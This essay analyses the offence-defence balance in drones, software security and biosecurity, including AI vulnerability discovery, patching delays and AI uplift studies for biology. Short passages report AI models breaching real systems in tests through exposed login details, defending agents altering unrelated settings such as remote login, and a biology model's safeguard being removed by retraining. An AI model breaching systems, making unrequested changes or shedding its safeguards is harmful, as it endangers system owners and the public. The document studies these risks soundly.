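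The small drones that came afterwards are harder to fit into this account, because they are too cheap and numerous for expensive air defences to deal with. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that such drones were causing 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. But they found that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their target, mostly because of jamming and mistakes. An army can still do well despite these losses if each drone costs $500, since even at a 70 per cent failure rate it spends only about $1,700 per hit.

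Both findings fit a balance that has shifted towards attack for some objectives and towards defence for others. Cheap long-range drones have helped attackers strike cities and power grids, at least until interceptors catch up. On the ground, drones seem to have helped defenders, because troops and vehicles that gather for an assault cannot hide from them. In 2025 Russia had hundreds of thousands of soldiers killed or wounded and took about 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory.

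## Software: finding and fixing vulnerabilities

A software patch gives the defender a greater advantage than a drone interceptor does. An interceptor destroys one drone, and the next raid requires more interceptors. Once written, a patch can fix the same vulnerability in every copy of the program, so attackers can no longer use that vulnerability against anyone who installs the patch.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read private files or shut down a service. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Governments and criminals stockpile them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation against Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, used four zero-days in Windows, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. In their model, the "defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing a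 program, including its makers, its users and outside researchers. Attacker and defender search the same code for the same mistakes, so the result depends on how much their discoveries overlap.

### A thousand flaws

Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, and let *A* and *D* be the efforts of attacker and defender, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is

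E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying them assumes that the two sides search independently, so that the defender is no more likely to have found a flaw the attacker has found than any other flaw.

In a system with 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 100, the defender has missed 90 per cent of the flaws the attacker found, which leaves the attacker with 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250, and if each finds 900, the attacker has 90 again.

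| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Attacker's zero-days | Flaws an attacker must find to hold 50 zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 56 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 100 |
| 900 | 10% | 90 | 500 |
| 950 | 5% | 48 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | no number is enough |

This is the OD-scaling of the invasion model, with flaws in place of points along a front. The last column shows how much effort an attack takes. To hold 50 zero-days, an attacker needs a fifth of the defender's effort if the defender has found 500 flaws, but has to find every flaw in the system if the defender has found 950.

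The figures at the bottom of the table look better for defenders than they are, because an attacker may need only one zero-day. If both sides make equal efforts, the expected number of zero-days doesn't fall below one until each side has found 999 of the 1,000 flaws. Finding only some of the flaws works much better against attacks that need several at once, as Stuxnet did. If an attack depends on four particular flaws and the defender has found half of all flaws, the chance that the defender has missed all four is one in 16.

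### Is it worth looking?

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain very little from finding security holes. He reasoned that attackers probably do not know about a flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it takes almost nothing away from them. In his view, if both sides searched harder, attackers would gain far more than defenders. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation later studied how often separate searchers find the same flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe this as the most sophisticated such study when they wrote, and add that it supported Rescorla's premise but did not settle the matter.

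Under this formula, each flaw the defender finds reduces the attacker's stock of zero-days by *A*/*N* on average, because that is the chance that the attacker had found it too. If the attacker has found 100 of 1,000 flaws, a defender who doubles its finds from 100 to 200 only reduces the attacker's zero-days from 90 to 80. If the attacker has found 900, the same 100 extra finds remove 90 zero-days. Rescorla's argument therefore holds while both sides have found only a small share of the flaws, and fails once they have found most of them.

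Nobody knows *N*, because undiscovered flaws can't be counted. The best clue is what a much better tool finds in old code.

### What the formula leaves out

Attackers and defenders may not search independently. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the first row of the table, the defender has found 10 per cent of the attacker's 100 flaws. If shared tools raised that overlap to 60 per cent, the attacker would have 40 zero-days instead of 90, with no extra effort by either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by human testers, and that this could cancel out the attacker's early gains from automation. However, only defenders who run the tool before the attacker does would benefit.

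Programmers also keep writing new flaws. Suppose they add 200 a year, and defenders find and fix a fixed share of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 200 divided by that share, the level at which defenders fix as many flaws as programmers add. If defenders fix 10 per cent a year, that level is 2,000 flaws, and if they fix 50 per cent, it is 400. Even at 90 per cent it is about 220, because each year's new code contains more flaws. Defenders therefore have to keep finding and fixing flaws to maintain saturation in software, whereas a fortress wall mostly needs building once.

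The model's most important omission is the delay in patching. In the model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, and then every user has to install it. If each side has found 900 flaws but users have installed patches for only half of the defender's, the attacker can use 495 flaws instead of 90. Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw's existence to attackers who had not found it. The defender's search therefore benefits users who install patches promptly but may leave others worse off than if the defender had not searched.

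### AI begins to search

In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that human testers still found flaws that automated tools could not. By 2026 AI models were finding thousands of serious flaws. That April the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own software before attackers had a similar model. About a month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

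Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older model. People had been searching Firefox for flaws for two decades, so unless most of the 271 were recent, earlier searches had missed many of them. This suggests that Rescorla was right about the conditions at the time, but that they are now changing.

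Patching flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and classified 6,202 as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent.

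That share was bound to be low so early, because developers by convention have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But it admits that it was adding to the load on maintainers who already had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Companies that used one of Anthropic's publicly available models on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because, according to Anthropic, they didn't have to go through volunteers.

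If only 14 per cent of the flaws the defender found had led to a patch, the attacker in the 900-flaw example could still use about 785 flaws, nearly as many as if the defender had never searched.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is normal practice, and Mozilla's patches are evidence that the model found real flaws. Schneier's last point may matter more. If other models are just as good, attackers may have them too, and defenders have less of a head start than Anthropic supposes.

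### Did attacks rise as well?

The number of publicly disclosed flaws rose quickly in 2026, and software makers issued patches at record rates. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that cyberattacks had not risen comparably by 22 September. However, Martin gives no figures for this, and other counts from the same year are less reassuring.

Eight days later Google's threat researchers published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). They counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, 2026). VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, has a broader catalogue, with nearly 500 entries for the first half of 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault,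 2026) summarises its results.

| Measure | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | Greig |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January to August 2026) | Greig |
| Median time from disclosure to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Poireault |
| Share of exploited flaws in use by the day of disclosure | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) | Poireault |

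These figures do not contradict Martin outright, because they count exploited flaws, not attacks, and criminals can use one flaw against a single company or a hundred thousand. Attacks also lag behind disclosure by a median of 80 days, so many attacks using the flaws disclosed in July and August would have come after both reports. The autumn finding is therefore better evidence that disaster had not struck by September than that it would not strike later.

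Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers moving quickly on serious flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in zero-days. Early in 2026, for example, an autonomous AI research tool found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more were doing the same. Finding the flaw was what a defender would want, but attackers still used the discovery against organisations that had not yet installed the patch.

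The number of exploited zero-days showed no clear trend before 2026. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though Google warns that it may not know of every case. In May 2026, Google identified the first zero-day exploit it believed had been developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale, but The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google stopped the attack before it began.

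VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, concludes that for now AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His figures suggest that AI-assisted disclosure has not been unusually dangerous. But they do not measure how well attackers search, because criminals who find flaws with AI do not report them to a public catalogue.

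The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, treats it as unsettled whether the balance will favour attackers or defenders. Tools that detect vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find and exploit them, and how to steer the balance towards safety remains an open question. According to a commentary from RUSI, the British defence think tank, people in the 2000s worried about new tools that automated parts of hacking, but attackers and serious defenders both adopted them. This precedent for a calm outcome fits the writer Maxwell Tabarrok's claim that cyber security has been stable since the 1970s. The RUSI commentary still warns that automation tends to be most disruptive before defenders adapt.

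### Technical problems and political problems

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects that period to be difficult. In September 2026 he published a blog post called *One does not simply defend agentically* ("agentic" AI systems take actions by themselves). Martin reports that it begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the problems of attack are always technical and those of defence always political.

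Chismon argues that attackers get clearer feedback than defenders. An attacker knows whether an attack has worked, and automated tools do well when success is that clear. A defender often has no such signal, since a quiet day may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed the intruder. Defenders also risk more when they make mistakes, because they work on live systems. A bad patch could cut off remote staff or stop the business from trading, whereas a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Chismon observes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a botched defence that does the same. A person therefore has to judge each action and take responsibility for it, so defenders cannot give AI as much autonomy as attackers can.

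The argument is strongest for installing patches and responding to intruders, and weaker for finding flaws, because a defender can search a copy of the code without touching live systems and can often test whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic's figures support this, since AI found flaws far faster than people could deal with them. The figures also fit Flake's maxim rather well, because companies with authority over their own code patched thousands of flaws within weeks, while flaws in open-source projects had to wait for overworked volunteers.

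Chismon does not think the problem is permanent. He suggests starting with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging each further step by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. His agency is also planning Cyber Shield, a system in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against threats in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how AI could greatly improve defence, for example by hardening systems and detecting threats. But Chismon says that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on, and that organisations should not wait for it.

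### Attack and defence in fifteen minutes

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI agents at both attack and defence by setting them against each other in 23 matches on a commercial training platform. The two teams in each match received identical computers with security flaws. One agent on each team tried to break into the other team's machine while a second defended its own. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Teams lost points if their defender disrupted the services that the machine was supposed to provide.

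| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defending agent patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Under the loosest definition of success, defence did much better than attack, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Under each of the two stricter definitions, defence did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

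Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and as evidence against an inherent advantage for attackers. That claim is too strong for 46 results. For the strictest definition, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defence to a 30-point advantage for attack, so a large attacker's advantage could easily have gone undetected. The tasks were also hard to compare, because defenders began with full administrator access while attackers had only a network address. The platform supplied no list of flaws, so nobody could tell whether a patch had fixed the relevant one, and a defence could count as complete only because the opposing agent had failed.

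The study had other weaknesses. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model is now well behind the best. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders.

The experiment is more informative about the side effects of defence. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Defending agents often changed settings that had nothing wrong with them, including those that control remote login. Such mistakes lose points on a training platform, but in a hospital or a bank they would be the kind of accident Chismon has in mind, which is why managers want a person to approve each change.

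### Organisations that patch late

A 15-minute match leaves out the slowest part of real defence, which is getting thousands of organisations to install a patch that already exists. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most of the danger lies here. Large technology companies will invest heavily in security and can use new methods quickly, but "trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have too few security staff and put off patching. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

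Even the more careful 32 per cent might have been too slow for the BeyondTrust flaw. A company that took the full two weeks to patch it would have been exposed for ten days after the first group of attackers began using it.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much damage can result from delays in installing patches. WannaCry was a malicious program that spread from one Windows computer to another, locked their files and demanded a ransom. The flaw it exploited began as a zero-day that the US National Security Agency had known about for years, but Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack. WannaCry still reached hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected only about $250,000.

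The credit agency Equifax learned of a serious software flaw in March 2017, and its staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old web application. Intruders got in through it in May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans in the 76 days before the company noticed. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not carried out the recommendations.

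Many careless organisations have so far escaped attack because they were not worth a skilled criminal's time. If an attack takes $10,000 of work, a criminal who expects to make $2,000 from a firm won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same firm becomes a profitable target, even with the same software and defences. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce this cost and to shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks.

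They accept that AI will help defenders too. For instance, it could keep an inventory of a company's machines, which might have revealed the forgotten Equifax application. But each company has to fit such tools to its own systems, which can take months or years, and security staff are already scarce. Money alone may therefore not solve the problem quickly, even though one forecast they cite put worldwide spending on cyber security at $213 billion for 2025.

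This is an important correction to the zero-day model, which treats all defenders as one and assumes that they will respond to a growing threat. Still, Murphy and Stone argue the point without measuring it. Their survey figures show that many firms patch slowly, and their two main cases show that slow patching can be disastrous, but both attacks happened before AI could have played much part. They predicted a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future. A year later, attackers were exploiting public flaws faster, which fitted the prediction, but on Martin's account the overall number of attacks did not fit it.

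Organisations that cannot patch quickly can protect themselves in other ways. In its June guidance, *Frontier AI*, New Zealand's NCSC (2026) calls effective security controls the best line of defence as AI uncovers more flaws. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication and thorough logging because they help even without a particular patch. Such measures also matter against AI attackers. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they used basic means, including login details that people had left exposed.

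Fixing vulnerabilities quickly depends on software being easy to change. A patch is almost free to copy, and an owner can usually install it without replacing the machine. Some equipment is harder to patch, as the Heartbleed flaw showed in 2014. The flaw was in a program that many products use to encrypt their communications. Web companies could install the simple fix quickly, but owners of industrial control systems and other equipment with the program built in had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never received a patch.

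## Pathogens and vaccines

A vaccine is like a software patch in that one design can protect everyone who receives it. But a factory has to make each dose, someone has to deliver it, often frozen, and the recipient has to agree to the injection. A pathogen, by contrast, copies itself inside the people it infects, and they pass it on, so a single release could in principle reach everyone on Earth.

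This is the main reason analysts so often call biology offence-dominant. In a typical version of the argument, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that an outbreak multiplies while researchers are still doing the slow, complicated work of developing a countermeasure, and that many viruses have no known cure.

### Doubling and delay

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and nobody has a vaccine. After *t* days the number of cases is 100 × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the number of days that cases take to double. (The formula fails once a large share of the population has caught the disease.)

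| Time for cases to double | Cases after 100 days | Cases after 332 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 million | nearly everyone |
| 14 days | 14,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 215,000 |

CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. For COVID-19, it took 332 days from the publication of the virus's genome to the first dose of a vaccine authorised after a large trial. Cutting that time to 100 days would help a great deal, but so would slowing the outbreak, which people can do without a vaccine.

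An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would infect *R* others in a population with no protection, defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections. That threshold is about 67 per cent when *R* is 3 and 93 per cent when *R* is 15, roughly the figure for measles. Stopping 93 per cent of infections can end an epidemic, whereas a missile defence that stopped 93 per cent of nuclear warheads would still let through enough to cause a disaster.

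### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that defensive measures have eradicated. It killed about three in ten people who caught it, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the disease was still killing perhaps two million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified eradication programme. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

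The smallpox vaccine took 181 years to reach everyone who needed it, or ten years counting from when governments began a serious effort. The ten-year programme cost only about $300 million. Health workers could look for cases and vaccinate the people around each one, so they did not have to vaccinate the whole world.

That method depended on several facts about the virus and its vaccine. The virus infected only humans, so it could not persist in animals. Nearly all patients developed an obvious rash, and they were rarely infectious before they fell ill. One dose of the vaccine protected people for years and worked even when given a few days after exposure, and the freeze-dried form remained usable in hot climates. Polio lacks some of these advantages. Most people who catch it have no symptoms, so health workers cannot find the virus by looking for patients. The campaign to eradicate polio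 began in 1988, with a target date of 2000, and is still unfinished.

Eradicating smallpox also created a weakness, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people born since then have no immunity. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer who worked in the building.

### COVID-19

Defenders developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years.

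| Date | Event | Days since genome | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the genome | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| 16 March 2020 | First trial dose | 65 | about 170,000 | about 7,000 |
| 8 December 2020 | First authorised dose after a large trial | 332 | about 68 million | about 1.5 million |
| 31 December 2021 | End of the first full year of vaccination | 720 | about 290 million | 5.4 million |

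(Russia and China had started giving vaccines to some people earlier, before their large trials had finished.)

Confirmed deaths understate the pandemic's toll. The WHO estimates, from the number of deaths above the normal level, that it killed about 4.5 million people in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021, so more people died in the year after the vaccine arrived than in the year before. One reason was short supply in low-income countries, where fewer than one in ten people had received a dose by the end of 2021. Another was that some people refused the vaccine, mostly in countries that had plenty of it.

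Moderna settled on its vaccine design within two days of seeing the genome. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the remaining 330 days. As with software, finding the fix was much quicker than getting it to everyone, and better design tools can do little to shorten the later stages.

Researchers disagree about how many lives the vaccines saved. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated 14 to 20 million in the first year. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million up to October 2024, partly because they assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected. Even by the lower estimate, the vaccines were very good value. The American programme to develop and buy them cost about $18 billion, while the International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024.

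The defenders were also lucky that scientists had spent years studying two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and already knew which protein a COVID-19 vaccine should target. By contrast, researchers identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine against it. COVID-19 was also fairly mild by Bostrom's standards. The WHO's estimate of 14.8 million deaths is 0.19 per cent of the world's population, about an eightieth of his threshold for civilisational devastation.

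Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the pandemic as a stress test of biological monitoring and examine what failed. The defence had an advantage in this test because nobody was trying to make the virus worse or release a second one.

### The record of attackers

States have gone furthest in preparing biological attacks. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other states in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme, which at its peak employed tens of thousands of people. *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021) counts more than two dozen institutes in the former Soviet biological and chemical weapons establishment and describes a later construction boom there.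 The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

The Soviet Union is not known to have used these weapons in war, but at least 66 of its own citizens died after anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The wind had carried the anthrax towards the southern edge of the city and not over its centre. The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax does not spread from person to person, but a contagious agent might have kept spreading.

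Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had thousands of members, a great deal of money, trained scientists and several years in which the police left it alone. It tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents, and as far as anyone knows it failed to hurt a single person. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the subway. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario requires only five semi-skilled people working for a year, so by this standard the real world of the 1990s was much safer than the one he describes.

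Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed jailed members of the cult for a 2011 study. They concluded that the cult had found biological weapons harder to develop than chemical ones, and that much of the necessary skill came only with practice. The cult's leaders also gave important jobs to loyal followers instead of looking for experts. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that even states with money and thousands of scientists struggled, because the skills depend on teams working together for years, and secrecy tends to break such teams up.

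These are good reasons to doubt that instructions alone would be enough. But they come from a handful of programmes, all decades old. Danzig and colleagues did not find them very reassuring, and compared tolerating groups like Aum to playing Russian roulette.

The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, also show that an attacker may not need an organisation. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them, although he died before any trial. Such an insider already has the skills that Aum lacked, and an employer has paid for the training.

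### Where "offence is favoured" comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that one study suggests offence is currently favoured in biosecurity and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology: Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It lists how the positions of attackers and defenders differ and judges which side each difference helps.

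Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, and Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, both summarise the result. Four of the five asymmetries favour the attacker:

- Speed: pathogens spread by themselves, whereas people have to develop, make and distribute vaccines.
- Cost: one dangerous sample is far cheaper than billions of doses of vaccine.
- Choice: an attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and the defender has to prepare for all of them.
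- Failure: an attacker can fail and try again, but the defender cannot afford to miss one pandemic.

The fifth favours the defender, who has more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work in the open. Turner expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

Neither summary includes a cost ratio or a contest success function. A count of four asymmetries to one does not measure the offence-defence balance, because one large asymmetry can outweigh several small ones. The asymmetry in access to skills and equipment was apparently enough by itself to defeat Aum, even though the other four favoured the cult.

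Some of the four arguments are also weaker than they look. The cost comparison leaves out the attacker's failed attempts, which can be expensive. Aum's programme cost far more than one sample and achieved nothing. The argument about choice assumes that every defence works against only one pathogen. The argument about failure overlooks that defenders can miss the first infections, and even quite a few more, and still stop an outbreak if each case leads to fewer than one other on average. RAND's conclusion is therefore plausible for a world that relies on vaccines, but it doesn't show that biology must favour the attacker whatever the defenders build.

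A state that wants to conquer its neighbour has little use for a disease that will spread back across the border, and this has probably helped keep contagious weapons out of wars. An essay on the blog The Course Correct uses an imaginary example to argue that defences can weaken this restraint. Stateground has a stock of contagious weapons but doesn't dare use them because it cannot afford to protect its own people. Its neighbour Countryland then closes its borders with impenetrable walls to keep out armies. The walls would also keep an epidemic inside Countryland, so Stateground can now attack more safely.

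The example is artificial, and the essay notes that an alliance between the two countries, or walls that let enough people through, would remove the problem. It is still a fair warning about defences that only one side has. It applies much less to the apocalyptic residual, because they would not be deterred by the risk of the disease spreading back to them.

### Has AI lowered the barriers?

If a lack of practical skill stopped Aum, a patient expert adviser might have changed the result. AI models can now provide something like that help. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, did better than 94 per cent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory work. That year, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

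*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people who have to do the work by hand. The study gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to do a set of practical tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' biological safety filters turned off. The other half could use only the internet.

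Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The AI group did get further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

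A 1.4-fold increase helps an attacker, but only modestly. In the simple model of the apocalyptic residual, 10,000 capable people give a median wait of 69 years before the first attack. Having 1.4 times as many people would reduce the wait to about 49 years.

On computer-based tasks the effect is much larger. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

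Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the wider evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and likewise conclude that AI gives real help, but mainly with digital work, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They also cite an analysis according to which this barrier is overstated. AI's usefulness depends on who is using it. A person working alone gains information but still has to do the laboratory work, while an organised group can divide the work among people with different skills, and insiders can bypass many of the controls.

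The trial's result could become outdated. It used models from mid-2025, and Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite tests in which newer models outperform experts at solving laboratory problems. Robots can already do some laboratory work under a model's direction, which might one day make up for the practical skills that the novices in the trial lacked. AI has also designed complete, working viruses, although these infect only bacteria. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in experiments.

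In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking its Claude model for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous (Kaelber 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users as scientists whose research could have supported weapons, and stresses that Anthropic blocked the chats although no law required it to. The five conversations show that people make such requests, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would have succeeded, or even whether all five had bad intentions.

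*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that nightmare scenarios have taken over policy on unconventional weapons, and the history of attempted attacks supports this view. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) replies in effect that governments should build layers of defence before an attack proves the danger. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), a RAND roadmap's lead author takes a middle position, that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds but defences should be ready when it does. This position seems to fit the evidence so far best, since the trial that found little effect used models more than a year old.

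### Checking orders for DNA

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which governments can guard. The nearest equivalent in biology is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. A company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

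Bostrom would go further. He suggests having a few closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Inspectors could then observe synthesis, much as they can observe a uranium enrichment plant.

The comparison with uranium is inexact because thousands of honest laboratories order DNA every day, and machines that make it now fit on a bench. Gounder finds gaps in the American rules on screening. Screening software has weaknesses too, since it has mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned sequences could escape it. This was in effect a zero-day found first by defenders, who warned the software's makers before publishing. After an update, the tools caught about 97 per cent of the most worrying sequences.

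Controls on the AI tools themselves are weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards in only 3 per cent. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers undid one such safeguard by retraining a model on the kind of data its developers had left out. Screening DNA is more promising because it works regardless of which model, if any, produced the design.

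### Defences that work on unknown pathogens

Vaccines and most drugs arrive late because developing them requires knowing the pathogen. Other defences block the routes by which pathogens spread, and people can install them years before an outbreak.

| Defence | Must someone identify the pathogen first? | Effect found | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Yes | From 2.5 million to 20 million lives saved from COVID-19 | $18 billion for the US programme |
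| Reusable half-mask respirator | No | At least a tenfold cut in what the wearer breathes in, if it fits | $30 each |
| Promoting ordinary masks in villages | No | 9.5 per cent fewer people with symptomatic COVID-19 | Pennies per mask |
| Germicidal light near the ceiling | No | 9.5 per cent of test animals infected, against 35 per cent | Varies with the building |
| Wastewater monitoring | Partly | Warning some days before cases appear in clinics | About $125 million a year for the US system |

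The two rows on masks differ so much because the first describes a device, while the second describes the effect of encouraging people to wear masks. The second row comes from a trial by Jason Abaluck and colleagues in 600 Bangladeshi villages, where a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Most people still did not wear masks, and cloth and surgical masks leak at the sides. More people would presumably wear masks in a deadlier outbreak, but no trial can show how many.

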